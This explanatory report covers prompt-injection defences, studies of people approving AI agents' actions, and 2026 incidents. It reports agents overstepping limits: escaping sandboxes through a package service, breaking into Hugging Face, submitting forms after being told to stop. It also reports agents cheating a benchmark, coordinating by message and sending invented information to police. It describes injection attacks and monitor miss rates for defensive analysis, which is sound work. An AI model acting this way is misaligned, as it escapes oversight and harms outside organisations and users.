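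Software outside the model can enforce a limit on attempts, but only if it recognises that the attempts come from one attacker. An attacker who writes from a new address each time looks like many different people. The attacker can also practise on a private copy of the agent, or on a different model, and send only the version that worked. The transfer rates of 63% to 93% in the email experiment suggest that this would often succeed.

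Limiting the attempts on each target also doesn't stop an attacker who writes to many people once each. At a success rate of 0.2%, an email to 10,000 assistants would compromise 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Web developers can meet a higher standard because parameterised queries stop SQL injection whatever the attacker types. A persistent attacker can search for the 5% of attacks that a product misses. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the first success takes 20 attempts on average.

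The case for partial protection depends on combining several layers of defence. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that Opus 5's training, together with detectors and the Auto Mode setting in Anthropic's coding agent, reduces successful attacks to "~0". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes similar layers at Microsoft, which combines marked-up prompts and detection with the information-flow checks in FIDES. It also describes an earlier Anthropic result, in which 1% of attacks succeeded, as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

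Three layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, if their failures were unrelated. That assumption fails against adaptive attackers, who can look for one text that gets past all the layers. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. An enforced layer such as FIDES differs because it blocks every call its policy forbids, however the attack is worded.

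Schneier, a security expert, takes a position between the two. He considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. His claim of general impossibility goes further than the theorem about indistinguishable situations, which applies only where such situations exist. His claim about progress fits the system-card results, at least for the attacks in those tests.

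The disagreement is partly about which attackers an operator expects. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited defence against unsophisticated attacks. If an inbox receives 10,000 mass-produced injections a year, a filter that stops 95% of them leaves 500. Those 500 might cause some pointless replies if the assistant can write only to colleagues on a list, but a single one could empty the user's account if the assistant can send money to any account.

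## Studies of people who approve an agent's actions

When software cannot determine whether a tool call is safe, it usually asks the user. CaMeL can do this when a recipient is unknown, Prudentia is designed to do it less often, and Meta's Rule of Two allows agents with all three risky properties to act with a person's approval. These designs rely on the user to refuse harmful requests.

An approval step protects users only if they see the action that will actually run, understand what it will do, have the time and attention to judge it, and can stop it. Software can ensure that users see the real action and can stop it. Experiments are needed to test whether people understand the action and pay attention, and the results are poor for the kind of prompt most products use.

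### What the prompt shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some show less and only ask whether to allow an action.

Users may not be able to tell what a command will do even when they can see all of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for running a Python set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of them, users had let every action run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to decide (some reports fall into both groups).

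The action shown to the user can also differ from the one that runs, as in Dongol's examples where the user approves a tool but not the exact call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the approval prompt show the call as trusted software recorded it, not as the agent describes it, and that the software check again if the arguments change.

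### Whether people understand the effect

An agent's request for approval can look harmless but be harmful because of what the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. An injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. To spot the problem, the user has to connect the file to the step that created it.

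Eighty unpaid volunteers judged requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The fourth interface, the consequence view, showed the same facts as the full log but added a sentence linking them, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

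| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the consequence view over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface. With better information, people also took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

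The linking sentence has to come from a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alerts on 120 legitimate cases. A user who relies on the sentence will probably miss whatever the monitor misses. When the monitor, with no person involved, blocked everything it flagged or could not assess, the number of attacked runs in which one agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

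### Noticing an attack while working

Those volunteers knew that their job was to approve or refuse actions, but people who use an agent at work are usually thinking about the work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards they asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

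With a warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%. These rates include people who answered "unsure", but only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. Before the tasks, 75.3% were confident they could spot problems with AI. Technical professionals did no better than other users.

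The comparison between the warnings is less reliable than the low overall rate, because the paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes. In one set, the reminder and the alert each had 60 participants, so the difference between their results would be three people. The alert also requires software that already recognises the output as suspicious.

People seem to react to signs of failure more than they inspect the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The study involved no attacker, but the agent sometimes produced a defect that passed the available checks. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident, but readily found defects that caused a visible failure.

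Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent, on sites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped avoid the manipulation but narrowed people's attention and took more mental effort. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting a recording play on, so their approval was hard to distinguish from inattention.

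### Attacks that leave the result intact

An agent can follow an injected instruction and still complete the user's task. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to change the user's password. The agent can change the password and then report the correct total.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call such an attack covert if the agent's final answer contains no sign of it, and overt if the answer reveals it. They examined 2,087 successful attacks of existing types and found that the answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. The agent had returned to the user's task after the injected one in 67.7% of the covert cases, and had stopped after the injected task in 70.9% of the overt cases.

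They then designed an attack to produce the covert pattern and tested it on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. The table shows the results with no defence and with Task Shield, which checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's task.

| Model | No defence: successful | No defence: covert | Task Shield: successful | Task Shield: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
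| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but 74% to 96% of those it missed were covert, compared with 47% to 80% without it. A user who judges the agent by its answers would therefore see very few attacks and might conclude that none were succeeding.

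The tested models are old, and another model rather than a user judged whether each answer revealed the attack. Even when an answer does reveal the attack, the user still has to notice it, and participants in the study by Li and colleagues rarely noticed anything. To find covert actions, a user needs an approval prompt before the tool call runs or a log written by the surrounding software, because the agent's own account may omit those actions.

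### What repeated prompts do to attention

Research on older security warnings gave reason to doubt that the usual approval prompts would work well. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones, in which few users read or understood the permission screen shown at installation, and a 2010 field experiment, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if they resembled familiar ones. They also cite a large 2013 study of browser warnings, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Better-designed prompts might therefore help.

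Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

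The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an alternative to manual review. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if one in 200 were harmful. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more informative because it shows that people do refuse when a question seems worth their attention, although many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety.

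Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard can be less safe because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest rate is somewhere below asking about every action.

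### Letting users set rules in advance

One way to ask users for fewer approvals is to let them set permissions beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

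One group approved or refused every action, blocking 59.6% of the unrequested actions and letting 94.1% of the required ones run. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all the unrequested ones, for people to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

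The third group did worse mainly because its members put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Every private-data action in the test was unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything they had requested, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, which is a direct form of perceived security.

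The table compares the studies in which people could refuse a specific action. For Yan's study, "harmful" means unrequested.

| Study and interface | Participants | Harmful requests shown | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence view | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
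| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% | – |

The refusal rate was by far the lowest where harmful requests were rarest. The studies' tasks and participants differ too much to show that rarity was the cause. But real attacks are also rare, so the two smaller studies probably overstate how well people would do at work.

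### Auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the person who approves actions with a classifier. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. The classifier, a language model, reviews every other action and decides whether to block it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This prevents an injection in a web page from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents the agent from persuading it to allow an action. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent about likely injections.

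The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

| Test set | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

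The second pass removes nearly all the false blocks but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up some code changes does not authorise overwriting their history. Current agents make the same kind of mistake when they treat permission for one request as permission for another.

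The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers stopped 6, or about 5%, compared with their overall rate of 13.6%. A tired reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have added very little, although the numbers are small.

Results from other tests are less consistent. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, supplied synthetic attacks to train against, the miss rate on its attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an early stress test with 128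 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which the classifier never reviews.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans, starting the next week. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

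### Two hundred requests a day

A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts, because the software can let actions run inside it and ask the user only when an action would cross its boundary. According to Anthropic, this is safe but takes work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them harmful, and a reviewer who sees them all catches 30% of the harmful ones. On average, 21 harmful requests get through every 30 days. If each review takes 16.3 seconds, the median for the short description in the first experiment, the reviewer spends about 54 minutes a day on them.

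Now suppose the reviewer sees only the ten requests that would send data out, spend money or change something outside the sandbox. If the harmful request is always among them and the reviewer still catches it 30% of the time, reviewing takes under three minutes, but just as many harmful requests get through. Security improves only if the reviewer judges better. A catch rate of 75%, about what people achieved with the consequence view, would cut the number of harmful requests that get through to 7.5 in 30 days.

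| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful requests carried out in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200, reviewer catches 30% | 54 min | 21 |
| Ask about ten, reviewer catches 30% | 2.7 min | 21 |
| Ask about ten, reviewer catches 75% | 5.5 min | 7.5 |
| Ask about ten, reviewer catches 75%, boundary misses one harmful request in five | 5.5 min | 12 |
| Classifier misses 17% | None | 5.1 |
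| Classifier misses 81% | None | 24.3 |

This arrangement can still work better than asking about everything even if many harmful requests stay inside the boundary and run without a question. If a share m of harmful requests does so, the reviewer stops 0.75(1 − m) of them all, which exceeds 30% as long as m is below 60%.

The 75% catch rate is the doubtful assumption, because it comes from an experiment in which half the requests were harmful, while here only one in ten is. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts did no better than people who saw 18, though even 18 may be too few to tire anyone. The results in the classifier rows depend just as much on the kind of harm. They also leave out the legitimate actions the classifier would block, a little under one a day at the published rate of 0.4%.

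### When approval is enforced

An approval step can ensure that no call of a certain kind runs until somebody has agreed to its exact contents. This requires a runtime monitor, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent had instructions to confirm before acting, but began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

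A person's approval provides only perceived security, because the safety of the approved action depends on that person's judgement. The same distinction between enforced and perceived security applies to the rules in Yan's experiment. A "never" rule blocked an action whatever the participant might have thought later, while an "ask" rule protected the participant only if they then refused. In auto mode, software can force a call to go through the classifier, but the classifier is a model, and software cannot ensure that it judges correctly any more than it can for a person.

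Xiang and colleagues argue that people are needed most where the user's intention is ambiguous, because even a perfect model could not resolve such cases alone. They also observe that people often follow troubleshooting instructions from the internet without checking them, so a person is not necessarily a better judge than the model of whether to install a suggested package. Asking the user helps most when the user knows something the software cannot look up, such as whether the department head approved a travel refund.

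## Incidents and usage data from deployed agents

Security researchers have found prompt injection flaws in products already in use. In 2026, AI companies also reported agents that bypassed their limits even though nobody had attacked them. Both kinds of report usually show which protection failed and why.

### Prompt injection in three products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's mail and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, the attack described earlier, which sent a user's data out in the address of an image. The attacker only had to send one email, and the user did not have to click on anything.

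Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection and got around a rule that removes links. Microsoft also restricted where images could load from. This restriction worked as written, but private data could still leave the company because a permitted Microsoft address passed it on.

Microsoft finished patching the flaw in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. Users would have had little to report even if someone had, because the attack required no action from them. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025)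 notes that Aim Labs belongs to a company that sells AI security tools, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw in its own advisory.

Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Vendors usually fix such attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves. If Microsoft did the same, users lost little, because an assistant can answer questions about email without loading external images.

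The second case was harder to fix. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository. Anyone can file an issue there, and one issue contained an injection that led the agent to copy private information into a public pull request. The information included the names of private repositories, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so the attack harmed nobody.

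GitHub's access rules worked throughout. The agent used the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, and that account had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

Users relied on the approval prompt for protection. The Claude Desktop app required approval for each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent make this claim plausible, since about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

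Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. Software can enforce this by comparing the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls. The company, which sells a product that applies such rules, says the agent keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries". But the rule would prevent a developer from having the agent fix a public library using an error report from a private program that depends on it, because the agent has to read one repository and write to another.

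GitHub (2025) later announced a narrower limit, under which its remote server would scan tool calls in public repositories and block any that contained an exposed secret, such as a login credential. Users can generally choose to proceed anyway. The scanning hardly affects ordinary work, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

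The third case is the GitHub Copilot flaw from Dongol's second paper. A comment in a source file made the coding assistant turn off its own approval prompts, which was possible because the assistant could change the setting that controlled them.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub's MCP server | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read private data, show images | Read private repositories, write to public ones | Change its own settings, run commands |
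| Untrusted source | Incoming email | Issues on a public repository | A comment in a source file |
| Boundary people assumed | Injection filter, link removal, permitted addresses | Approval of each tool call | Approval of each command |
| What software enforced | The list of addresses | The account's access rights | The prompts, until the agent switched them off |
| Known harm | None | None | None |
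| What a fix takes away | Probably a route for loading images | Work across repositories, or posting recognised secrets | The agent's control of its own settings |

In the first and third cases, a fix could remove something few users needed. The GitHub server case fits the weak form of the claim much better, because some legitimate tasks require the same combination of permissions that makes the attack possible.

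### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet and separate from one another, but they had access to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

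Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had assumed that the agents could use the package service only to install packages. The service, which many agents shared, was connected to the internet because it had to download those packages. The agents got out through this connection, which OpenAI had provided so that they could do their work. According to the technical report, the controls "balanced security and utility" given OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time.

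This is a failure of what Dongol calls complete mediation, the assumption that an agent has no route to the outside except through the monitor. It also shows that enforced security, in which a limit outside the model holds "whatever the model outputs", works only if the enforcing software has no flaw the model can exploit. That assumption was fairly safe for an assistant that writes emails, but it is much less safe for a model whose task is to find unknown flaws in software, and these agents found several.

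The agents were trying to complete their task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI says some tasks may have no known solution. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the scoring software also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the later break-ins did not improve their scores.

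The agents' messages to one another had some of the effects of prompt injection, although no outside attacker steered the agents. One agent paused after reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. It continued when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker exploited the same weakness by forging messages from the user. Other agents in the incident read the messages and declined to take part. Better resistance to false authority might have kept the paused agent from continuing, but it would not have stopped the agents that started looking for a way out before they received any messages.

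OpenAI's staff also had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to connect suspicious activity with an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly treats these as missed warnings, but the responders' job was harder than it looks in hindsight, because some signs of an attack are expected when a test asks agents to attack software.

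To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had left out protections that its products have. It later found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Break-ins could still occur over many runs. If the original rate were 10% per run, for example, a 100-fold reduction would bring it to 0.1%, and running all 898 tasks once would still have about a 59% chance of producing at least one break-in, assuming independent runs.

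OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay shows that they would catch a repeat of the incident, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one.

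### Other agents that exceeded their limits

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The tests had been wrongly assumed to be set up to keep the models' attacks away from real targets.

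A wider review found less serious cases outside cybersecurity. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several of them:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script there and used it to run commands on the server.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it.
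- In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The recipients' system flagged it as spam.
- Some models got around restrictions in their web tools, or reached data that normally costs money.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some came from the company's internal use of Claude as well as from tests.

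The form is an example of a limit that existed only in the prompt, because the agent was told not to submit forms but had permission to do so. The accounts don't suggest that the website told the agent to submit anything, so an injection detector would have had nothing to detect. A technical block on submitting forms would have worked, but it would also have blocked any form the user wanted to send.

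The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests that gave the models live internet access. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of this activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and that two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models had live access, the testers were relying on them to stay within the task, and these actions went outside it.

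Persistence seems to be part of the explanation. OpenAI describes a newer model that can work towards a goal over a long period through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Users want an agent to try another approach when a tool fails, but that persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is a security limit, so the agent has to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart.

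These incidents show that the problem extends beyond prompt injection, since removing every stranger's text from an agent's input would not have prevented them. Dongol's proofs don't cover them either, because the proofs assume that the model cannot change the steps of the plan. Limits on tool calls still apply, since a monitor can refuse a forbidden call regardless of why the model requested it. The incidents therefore strengthen the case for enforcing limits outside the model, although the break-in at Hugging Face also shows the risk of relying on any single limit.

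### What it costs to withdraw access

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier (most advanced) models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second escape followed on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to reach search engines directly failed. It then found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access, which it used to send questions to a public chatbot.

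The monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody cancelled it. Monitoring does not block actions by itself, so it protects outside systems only if something stops the agent in time.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During training, the models no longer have access to the live internet and instead use a large collection of saved web pages, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports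 that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, and may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI says that training and "most" evaluation don't need the live internet.

The change was less drastic than some people had expected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his view and that of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different resources. OpenAI kept some outside connections for running and monitoring its experiments, so its researchers did not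 have to move, but an agent could still attack those connections.

Removing an agent's access can create pressure to escape. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into the package service. The September incident began when the agent's search tool returned nothing useful. An agent working offline cannot complete a task that depends on a page nobody saved. An operator who removes access therefore has to remove the tasks that need it or give the agent an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI says it is training its models to report broken tasks and stop safely, but software cannot guarantee that they will.

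Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power, an estimated 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Responders are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, so false alarms will delay some legitimate work.

OpenAI tested the new restrictions by having teams of agents try to break them. The agents escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real computer), moved between systems and found ways to communicate across boundaries. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws they discovered. Because the agents could adapt, this test is much better evidence than a fixed one.

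In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

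Anthropic made a similar choice on 9 October, restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. In a test, its new blocking tools blocked all the cases it had reported, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay.

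By November, OpenAI had settled on different protections for training and deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training should happen without live internet access and that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. As models gain broader access in deployment, the company relies more on their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend, and on controls in the surrounding system.

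A model can learn to book flights on a saved copy of an airline's website, but a customer's agent needs the live site to buy a ticket. Developers can therefore remove internet access during training with fairly little loss, since no outside user relies on the agent's work. Removing it from a product would take away much of what the customer is paying for. This supports the weak form of the claim for tasks that need live access, although a product can still limit which sites an agent visits and what it may do there.

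### Why case reports do not give a failure rate

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, and a good report can identify which assumption was wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face disproves the claim that agents in that sandbox could not reach the internet. Estimating how often agents escape from sandboxes would also require knowing how many similar runs took place and what happened in each.

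The three product cases are even weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed. Researchers chose the targets, wrote the injections and published the attacks that worked. Emails stopped by a filter would not have been reported. Attacks can also succeed unnoticed, especially covert ones that don't disrupt the user's task, so the number of published cases could overstate or understate how often attacks succeed.

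Suppose companies report ten data thefts by prompt injection in a year. That would be one reported theft per million hostile messages if their agents had read ten million of them, but one per thousand if they had read only ten thousand. If companies detected only a tenth of the thefts, the true rate would be ten times higher in either case.

Scanning public code, tool packages and web pages for planted injections would help with part of this calculation, but it counts hostile items, not the agents that read or acted on them. One malicious package with a million users could matter more than a thousand that nobody installed. The count also depends on what the scanner treats as hostile, which is a concern when the company publishing the figure sells protection against the same threat.

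The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after July and has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company without detailed records might have found only the incident that Hugging Face disclosed. OpenAI's larger number is therefore not good evidence that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents.

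Even an independent investigation covers only what the investigators are asked to examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had begun leaving messages in May. The UK institute's 19 actions are also limited evidence. They show that the models repeatedly exceeded their instructions, but readers cannot treat the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as a difference in rates without knowing the number and length of each model's runs.

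Developers are in the best position to fill this gap. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external uses, so it could publish how many tool calls it examined, how many it blocked and how many harmful ones it discovered afterwards. Those figures would leave out whatever the monitors missed, but they would at least allow known incidents to be calculated as a share of the calls examined.
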